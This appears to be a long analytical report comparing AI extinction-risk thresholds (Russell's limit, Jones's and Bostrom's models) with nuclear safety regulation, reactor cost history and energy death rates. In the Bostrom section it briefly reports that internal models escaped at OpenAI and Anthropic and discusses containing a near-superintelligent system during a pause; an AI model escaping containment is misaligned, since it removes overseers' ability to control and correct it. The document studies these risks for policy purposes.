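Krueger's last argument is that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so each company's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too.

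Judging a model by the risk it adds works when the risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3%, and each would account for about a third of it. But humanity can only go extinct once, so each developer adds less risk as the risk from the others grows. One of Krueger's critics imagined three developers, each 80% likely to build a system capable of killing everyone, with a 10% chance that the first such system would be safe. The chance of extinction is then 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

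Krueger accepted the correction, but it makes marginal risk look like a worse guide to extreme dangers. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that quitting alone would barely help, even though the danger would disappear if all three quit.

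## Near-zero tolerance for irreversible catastrophe, and its critics

Supporters of the fifth view think the risk of killing everyone, or of leaving humanity permanently unable to recover, needs its own limit close to zero. The limit would apply to the total risk from all companies instead of being divided among them, and the developer would have to prove that a system met it.

### Why extinction might need its own rule

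Safety rules often improve after accidents. Engineers could learn from Three Mile Island because they survived it, but extinction would leave nobody to correct a risk limit that was too loose. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, survivors might understand the mistake and still be unable to undo it.

Consent is also a problem. A nuclear worker accepts extra risk in return for a wage, and someone who dislikes living near a reactor may be able to move, but nobody can move away from an AI system that threatens the whole species. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has compared the race between AI companies to Russian roulette, as Bove reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026).

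Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, possibly trillions of people. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as deadly for people alive today, but the survivors might rebuild.

These reasons support different rules. The lack of a second chance justifies a wide safety margin. The lack of consent is as much a reason to set the risk threshold publicly as to set it low. Only the loss of future generations makes extinction far worse than its death toll alone would suggest.

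### Russell's limit and the companies' estimates

In the newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is much worse, he would accept only a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of it. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell gave pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which he compared the limit to the background risk from asteroids and put it at about 1 in 100 million a year.

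That is 100 times stricter for any one person than the level of risk HSE calls broadly acceptable. It is still fairly lenient for humanity as a whole, allowing an average of 80 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The proportional limit compared earlier with the Dutch one would allow extinction only once in 80 trillion years.

People inside the companies give far higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Dwivedi's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in the same week Paul Christiano, a safety researcher about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety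 team, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The interview with Russell also attributes estimates of 25% to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to Google's, Sundar Pichai, but gives no period for either.

Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. It is also 100 times the level at which HSE would call the risk to a member of the public unacceptable, so regulators could reject it without a special rule for extinction. The expected toll would be about 80 million deaths a year, more than the current total of roughly 62 million from all causes.

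These estimates are personal judgements, and Russell testified that he did not know where such numbers come from. But even if Hubinger's estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 times Russell's limit. At that level the two standards would no longer lead to the same conclusion, because 1 in 100,000 a year falls within HSE's tolerable band.

### Whether anyone could meet the limit

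Experience can't show that a system meets Russell's limit. It would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 100 million. A developer would have to prove that the system meets the limit from an understanding of how it works, and Russell testified that nobody has that understanding yet.

Russell thinks this is a reason not to build such systems. In a statement to a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. Under that rule, as under a strict reading of ALARP, not knowing whether a system is safe counts against its developer.

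A near-zero limit would still allow some AI. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, has no obvious way to end humanity. General-purpose models are harder to approve, because a risk that Hubinger calls "low" could still be thousands of times above the limit. Applied literally, the limit might ban models that people already use.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, avoids this problem by using no number and covering only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000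 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Altman and Amodei, who had both signed a 2023 letter calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, were not among the initial signatories.

Requiring public support answers the objection about consent, at least for people who get a say. In poll results quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Requiring scientific consensus is easier to meet than a threshold of 1 in 100 million, but the Statement doesn't define how much agreement is enough, so supporters and opponents of building superintelligence could argue about that indefinitely.

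A near-zero limit on the risk from AI also leaves out the risks of going without it. Nobody can prove that a world without superintelligence has less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year of ending through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If a safe superintelligence would greatly reduce those dangers, banning it could raise the total risk of extinction. Regulators could instead limit the net change in risk, but developers would then justify a known danger by promising reductions elsewhere, which are just as hard to prove.

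### Jones's calculation

Even a risk of extinction might be worth taking if the benefits were large enough. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, works out how large a risk that could be. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with the value a person gets from a year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000.

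If γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 today, 6.9 to someone ten times richer, and never more than 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of a year by at most a sixth. With logarithmic utility, that value has no ceiling, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble.

Jones then imagines a planner who can introduce an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but might immediately kill everyone. The planner adds up the value of all lives over time. Their total weight falls by 2% a year, after allowing for births, deaths and a preference for the present. With γ at 2, the totals are:

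- Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI, if everyone survives: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

In each line, 350 is the value of living at the ceiling forever, and the amount subtracted is the loss from not having reached it yet. The planner should accept the AI if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, which is 4.9%.

Suppose the AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The weight then falls by only 1.5% a year, and the total with AI becomes 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ (0.015 + 0.10) = 458. The acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives raise it so much because the ceiling limits the gain from extra consumption but not the gain from extra years.

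| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The answer depends heavily on γ, which economists can't measure precisely. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. Jones's formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 10% in exchange for faster growth alone, which is where Hubinger's estimate begins. A planner would refuse a 10% risk if γ were 2 but readily accept it if γ were 1.01.

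### Whose lives the calculation counts

Jones's planner counts future people but gives half of the weight to the next 35 years. If the planner hardly discounts the future and AI doesn't extend life, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even in exchange for infinite consumption. This result supports Russell's side.

If AI does extend life, the result reverses. Jones finds that risks above 90% can be acceptable if AI halves the death rate and there is very little discounting. Birth rates stay the same in this version, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

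These results assume that death rates would never fall without AI. If medicine would achieve the same gains a century later, AI only brings them forward, while extinction would still eliminate every later generation. Someone who cares about the distant future then has little reason to accept a large risk of extinction.

The planner also does not ask for anyone's consent. Jones points out that the calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of everyone dying is worse, and counting their view could lower the acceptable risk.

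People would also choose different limits. In a simpler version of Jones's model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries some chance of extinction. With γ at 2, someone with average consumption would accept up to a 1.7% chance of extinction a year. Someone with half as much consumption would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Any limit a government chose would expose some people to more risk than they wanted, or prevent others from taking a risk they would accept.

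### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make that AI less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000.

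The main example assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation ignores future people. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

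Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Weighing costs against benefits can therefore justify a huge safety effort, but it doesn't lead to Russell's limit. In the main example, the risk left after all that spending averages about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly 70,000 times what Russell would allow.

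### When delay costs lives and when it buys information

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them.

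Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. This counts only people already alive, and compares launching now with never launching at all. The same sum would approve a launch certain to kill 96% of people if the rest lived for 1,400 years. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that adding up years ignores other things people want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom doesn't offer 97% as a policy, and goes on to ask how long to wait if waiting makes the launch safer.

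In the basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
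|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Delays are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast.

However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for judging short delays. The model converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever a person's age. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using that rate lengthens the best delay in the second row from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch to 6%. Allowing for people growing older would shorten the delay slightly.

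Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would weigh the risk from AI against the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay, and would ignore deaths from old age. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 a year (an invented figure), the best delay in the second row would be about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would be below 1%. Binder uses similar reasoning in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though selfish people should accept a higher one.

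A delay would also cause fewer deaths if narrower AI tools, which the Statement on Superintelligence would not restrict, could find cures. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

A delay can also help people learn how dangerous a system is. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The system then takes a test, and its chance of failing equals its risk. A pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a failure raises it to about 80%. A pass doesn't make the system safer, but it gives the developer a better reason to launch it. The test is useful only if the developer would hold back after a failure. It also can't prove that the risk is near zero, since even endless passes would only bring the estimate down to 1%.

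Bostrom expects developers to get the most useful information once they have a system close to superintelligence and can study it directly. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. People might learn less from an earlier pause, which could also push the work into military programmes or become permanent.

This plan depends on containing the system during the pause. The Statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, not just releasing it, so its supporters would regard the test as part of the gamble. Some recent evidence supports them. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that internal models had escaped at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If developers can't contain weaker systems, they should learn to do so before building one that could kill everyone, even though Bostrom expects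 safety research to go more slowly until then.

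## Whether safety regulation made nuclear power expensive

The argument that open-ended safety duties block safer technologies assumes that safety rules made nuclear power expensive. American reactors did become several times more expensive from the late 1960s on, and new safety requirements were probably one of the main reasons, but nobody has separated their effect from that of poor management. The requirements that researchers can link to higher costs mostly concern preventing accidents and checking construction quality. There is much less evidence that ALARA, which concerns routine radiation doses, raised costs.

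### What American reactors cost

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study by the US Energy Information Administration, covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives averages, with costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

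| Construction began | Reactors | First estimate of overnight cost | Actual overnight cost | Expected building time | Actual building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 4.6 years | 8.9 years |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 4.9 years | 11.0 years |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 5.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 5.7 years | 11.0 years |
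| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |

The later rows leave out the slowest projects, because the study includes only reactors due to open by the end of 1986.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, nobody in the United States began building another reactor until 2009, so researchers have to judge the accident's effect from reactors that were already under construction. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compiled the largest data set, which covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. They summarise their results in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the policy analyst Roger Pielke, reports that in their data, American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight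 cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The accident didn't cause all of that difference. Most of the reactors unfinished at the time were also newer, begun when costs were already higher. Reactors begun in 1968–69 typically opened before the accident, yet they cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier. Some of the unfinished reactors were still built fairly quickly and cheaply. St. Lucie 2 in Florida opened in 1983 after about six years of construction and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while some others cost nearly $11,000.

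Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American reactors both started and finished since the accident. Pielke puts their total cost at about $35 billion. Without interest, that is about $7,700 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, less than the most expensive projects of the 1980s.

### Costs were rising before Three Mile Island

The best-known early attempt to explain the increase is the energy analyst Charles Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, which compared completed nuclear plants with completed coal plants. *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) restates the findings. In 1971 a nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant of the same capacity, and by 1978 it cost 1.5 times as much. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a nuclear plant could cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build and still match coal's lifetime cost. On these figures, new reactors had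 lost their cost advantage before the accident.

The comparison with coal helps rule out some explanations. Builders of both kinds of plant hired from the same workforce, borrowed in the same markets and served customers whose demand was slowing. Komanoff's coal costs also included the expensive equipment that plants had to add to remove sulphur from their smoke. Something specific to nuclear plants must have widened the cost gap, although high interest rates also raised their costs more because they took longer to build.

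Komanoff blamed safety requirements that regulators kept adding and applying more strictly during construction, together with managers who couldn't cope with them. According to Pielke, Komanoff counted 21 regulatory guides on design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. That increase is suggestive, but the Energy Information Administration found that the number of regulations predicted costs no better than the calendar date did. Because the number rose every year, a statistical study can't easily separate the effect of new rules from the effect of anything else that changed steadily.

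In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the full cost of electricity leaving each of 99 American reactors, including financing and running costs. They mainly wanted to test forecasts for new reactors, and they argued that a forecast far from the historical median needs special justification. They also found that costs had risen before and after Three Mile Island. In a later article, Hultman and Koomey added that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Neither finding shows how much of the cost increase came from regulation.

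Costs began rising early in other countries too. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. But the early decline may be misleading. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the first reactors were small demonstration plants, whose costs are a poor guide to those of the much larger reactors that followed.

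### Dividing the increase by cause

About three-quarters of the cost increase in the Energy Information Administration's study came from builders using more labour, materials and equipment, which raised the overnight cost (the cost excluding interest). The rest came from interest, which licensing disputes and construction delays increase, and from prices that rose faster than inflation during construction.

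That quarter probably understates how expensive delay can be. Inflation was so high that real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so delay added unusually little to real costs. In nominal dollars, interest was a much larger share of the cost. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, cite an average of 46% of an American reactor's upfront cost. They criticise Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus for leaving interest out, as do Koomey and colleagues. If regulators caused the delays, that omission also understates the cost of regulation.

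The government study also found that, with other factors held constant, a reactor's overnight cost was about 9% higher for each year later that construction began. At that rate, the cost doubles in eight years. The study presumed that this reflected new regulation, partly offset by the industry's growing experience, but it measured only the effect of the starting date.

Projects that took longer to build also cost more. A 1% longer construction period was associated with a 1.2% higher overnight cost, even though overnight cost excludes interest. Average construction time rose from 91 months in the 1966–67 group to 132 months in the 1974–75 group, which would be associated with a cost about 1.6 times as high. Together, the later start and longer construction account for about a 3.1-fold increase in cost, compared with an actual increase of 3.8-fold.

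Long projects may have been expensive because regulators changed the rules partway through, or because managers kept idle workers on site or let morale collapse. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and it warned that the success of future policy depended on doing so.

It did find that utilities that managed construction themselves spent about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and that their costs fell as they gained experience. All the utilities faced the same regulator, but those that managed their own projects may have been more capable to begin with. Many utilities also misjudged the benefits of building larger reactors. A reactor 25% larger should have cost 12% less per kilowatt, but it took 18% longer to build, and the delay was associated with a 22% increase in cost.

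*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 categories and follows each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost over that period.

That 72% is not the share due to regulation, because safety rules and bad planning both increase the engineering and supervision a project needs. The government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used lists new safety rules and designers' reactions to them as causes, as well as inadequate engineering before construction started, constant redesign and low morale.

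Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed costs to regulation only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspections and other safety checks that interrupted work, and another 30% to research and development, which includes design changes. They attributed the remaining 40% or so to workers' performance declining for reasons other than direct safety requirements.

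These shares depend partly on the researchers' judgement about why work slowed down. They may also understate the role of safety. The newer containment helps cool the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick, and the study counts the thicker shell as a design change. The containment building is only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so its 30% may not hold for the whole plant.

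Labour productivity in nuclear construction clearly fell, but the causes are less certain. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and concrete by 50%. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of crowded work areas, clashing schedules, and missing tools and materials. Missing tools and materials, which have little to do with safety rules, accounted for 27% of unproductive time in a survey at six plants.

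One estimate does separate regulators' decisions from utilities' own. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* reports that retrofits added about 28% to capital costs, and attributes 12% of that increase to Three Mile Island, 50% to other regulation and 38% to utilities' choices. Retrofits that regulators required would therefore have added about 17% to the capital cost of a plant. That is substantial but far too little to explain why costs nearly quadrupled, though the estimate leaves out safety features that regulators required from the start.

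### Delays with other causes

Some of the delay that critics attribute to nuclear safety rules had other causes. In 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had interpreted a new environmental law too narrowly in approving the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The commission stopped licensing new plants for 18 months while it rewrote its rules. According to Pielke, the decision affected 88 reactors. Works in Progress cites a 1979 Congressional Budget Office estimate that each month of delay in building a reactor cost $44 million in 2025 dollars, about half of it in interest.

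Linda Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation also had a major effect on licensing and costs. Cohen blamed the regulators' inability to resolve certain issues.

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* reports that some utilities also postponed work on their own plants because demand for electricity was weak or they couldn't raise the money. Such delays in the 1970s gave regulators more time to introduce new requirements before a plant opened. The cost of meeting them would look like a cost of regulation in the records, although the plant might have avoided it if the utility hadn't postponed work.

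### Whether standard designs would have helped

Builders can't learn much from one plant to the next if every plant is different. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tested this in 2015 with data from the United States and France. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, they found that standardisation lowered costs in both countries and that new designs raised them. In France, costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

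Eash-Gates and colleagues found no such savings in their American data. They followed four standard reactor designs, and costs rose for all four as utilities built more of them. For three of the designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

The two results are compatible if American plants with the same reactor model were still not very standardised because utilities redesigned the equipment around it. A former NRC project manager, commenting on Pielke's article, recalls that almost every plant had its own control systems. Some utilities wanted a red light to mean "closed" and a green one "open", while others used green for normal and red for abnormal.

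But standardisation depends partly on regulation. When regulators change their requirements every year, two plants begun a year apart can't stay identical, even if the utility wants them to.

### France and South Korea

France and South Korea also regulated radiation, and their costs suggest that such regulation doesn't inevitably make reactors expensive. The reactors in France's first large series, of 900 megawatts each, typically took between five and a half and seven and a half years to build. According to a summary in *Nuclear Power* (Komanoff, 2026), a web page about Komanoff's work, an earlier study of 58 French reactors found that real costs rose 3% to 4% a year. Komanoff's figure for American plants was 14%.

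Koomey and colleagues think the French costs in Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus's data are too low. The official audit used for those costs left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, giving a total of €73 billion before interest instead of €83 billion. Adding 14% to every reactor's cost would raise French costs without changing the trend. The trend would be steeper only if the missing costs came mainly from later reactors.

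France is a weak test of ALARA in particular. The European Atomic Energy Community adopted the principle in 1980, when much of the French programme was already under way, and countries applied it unevenly. France had no codified technical rules for nuclear safety until the end of the 1970s. A small group of engineers and officials decided privately what was safe enough, a system critics called "French cooking". France also had a single state-owned utility, which ordered dozens of similar reactors. Because it had a cooperative regulator, a standard design and an experienced customer at the same time, nobody can tell from its record how much each affected costs.

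South Korea's reactor construction costs fell. In 2010 dollars, its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while two begun in 1997 cost $1,690. More recent ones cost between $1,762 and $2,061. South Korea started with large imported reactors, skipping the demonstration stage, and then built a standard design repeatedly through one utility.

That utility supplied the figures, and Koomey and colleagues point out that nobody has independently audited them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the paper by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus gives inconsistent numbers of Korean reactors, ranging from 24 to 28, and they suspect that some of the costs are estimates for unfinished plants. They note that about $2,000 per kilowatt is at the high end of what reactors begun in the 1970s cost worldwide. On that comparison, South Korea avoided the cost increases seen elsewhere but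 didn't make nuclear power unusually cheap.

A 2012 scandal over parts certification delayed several Korean reactors. Weak enforcement of quality rules may therefore explain part of the country's cost advantage, though the cost data can't confirm this.

South Korea is also an exception. Koomey and colleagues observe that it is the only one of the seven countries where costs appear to have fallen in the modern era. West Germany had strict standards and frequent court challenges, so its rising costs fit the case against regulation. But costs also rose in Canada and India. In Japan, reactors took only about four years to build on average, yet those begun from the 1980s on cost more than those begun in the 1970s. Arnulf Grubler argues that costs rose because each generation of reactors was larger and more complicated than the last. This partly overlaps with the regulatory explanation, because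 much of the added complexity came from backup safety systems.

### What went wrong at Vogtle

Vogtle's problems were mostly in construction. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy traced the overruns to four causes. Some components failed 40% to 80% of their tests and needed rework. Factories delivered prefabricated sections late and incomplete. Engineers hadn't finished enough of the design when construction started, and the workforce had little experience because the country hadn't started building a reactor in 30 years.

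None of these is a new safety requirement, although quality rules determine what counts as a failed test. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3, which suggests that the builders improved with experience under the same rules.

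Komanoff spoke at a large rally against nuclear power in 1979 but now supports building more reactors. In *Beyond Vogtle* (2026), Komanoff and James Boucher blame Vogtle's cost on Georgia Power, the plant's lead owner, which they say also bungled the first two reactors at the site in the 1980s. They expect future American reactors to average $8,200 per kilowatt or less before interest, half of what they say Vogtle cost. Pielke puts Vogtle's cost before interest at only $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars, which would make the forecast improvement much smaller.

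Safety rules may still have raised costs indirectly. If they helped end orders for new reactors in the 1970s, they also helped create the 30-year gap that left Vogtle without experienced workers. But weak demand and high interest rates contributed to that gap too.

### ALARA or accident rules

Critics often group ALARA with rules meant to prevent or contain a meltdown, such as requirements for backup pumps, fire protection, stronger structures and careful inspection of welds and concrete.

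Works in Progress blames ALARA for much of the increase in American costs, citing the growth in materials. Between 1973 and 1980, the cable in a typical plant rose from 670,000 to 1.3 million yards, and the concrete from 90,000 to 162,000 cubic yards. Some of the concrete was probably shielding against routine doses. But backup systems also need cables, and stronger buildings need more concrete, so these totals don't show how much of the increase was due to ALARA.

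The timing also counts against ALARA as the main cause. The NRC formally adopted it in 1975. By then, according to Komanoff, a team from Harvard and MIT had already found that the cost of nuclear plants was rising two to three times as fast as that of coal plants. An earlier effect is still possible, because international experts had recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" since 1959. But the clearest measured effect of regulation is on the containment building, and it comes from inspections and quality checks on a structure designed for accidents. None of the main cost studies estimates ALARA's effect separately.

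A backup pump might prevent a disaster, while a filter that reduces routine radiation doses can avert only a little harm. Showing that accident rules were expensive therefore doesn't show that they were excessive.

### How to separate the causes

The best test would compare nearly identical reactors with the same owner and builder, some finished before a new rule took effect and others still under construction when it did. Researchers would then trace each design change and each piece of repeated work to an accident rule, a radiation rule, the utility's own choice or a builder's mistake. The Energy Information Administration called for detailed plant histories of this kind in 1986. Without them, it is almost impossible to separate the cost of a rule from the cost of responding to it badly.

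If the NRC removes the ALARA duty as planned, a company could soon price the same reactor with and without the features it had added to satisfy ALARA, with every accident rule still in place. The difference in price would be how much the duty adds to the cost of a modern design. It wouldn't settle what happened in the 1970s, but a small difference would make it hard to argue that removing ALARA will make new reactors much cheaper.

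## What replaces a technology that strict rules hold back

Even if safety rules made reactors more expensive, this led to more deaths only where something more dangerous replaced them. Coal plants are far more dangerous than reactors, but wind farms are about as safe.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers compare energy sources by the deaths each causes per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures below come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

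| Source | Deaths per TWh | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Air pollution and accidents, at European plants |
| Oil | 18 | The same |
| Gas | 3 | The same |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, spread over output from 1965 to 2021 |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |

The fossil-fuel death rates come from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007). According to Our World in Data, 88% to 99% of these deaths result from long-term effects, mainly of breathing polluted air. The rates are statistical estimates because death certificates don't attribute deaths to power stations.

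The rates are probably too low, because they are based on European plants with strict pollution controls and because later research found air pollution to be more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. At the world's 2021 electricity output, the old rates imply 280,000 deaths a year from fossil fuels. Our World in Data's calculation from newer research gives between 1.1 million and 2.55 million, which would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (Our World in Data, 2026) still relies on the 2007 paper because better figures for each fuel are not available.

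The nuclear rate is based on the assumption that Chernobyl killed 433 people and Fukushima 2,314. Nearly all of the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, not from radiation. The rate leaves out the cancers that the linear no-threshold model would predict among the millions of people who received small doses from Chernobyl. Markandya and Wilkinson's nuclear rate, which is based on that model, is 0.074. But the ranking doesn't depend on this choice. Nuclear power would be as deadly as gas only if its accidents had killed about 270,000 people, and as deadly as coal only if they had killed 2.4 million.

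### What happened when reactors closed

Average death rates can't show which power plants run more when a reactor stops. For that, economists have studied actual closures.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after Fukushima, and two more by 2017. Because it was also building wind and solar farms quickly, a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each plant's electricity output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and weather. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures.

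The closures removed about 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh. Jarvis and his co-authors estimate that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, or about 21 for each TWh of nuclear electricity lost. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths halved, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

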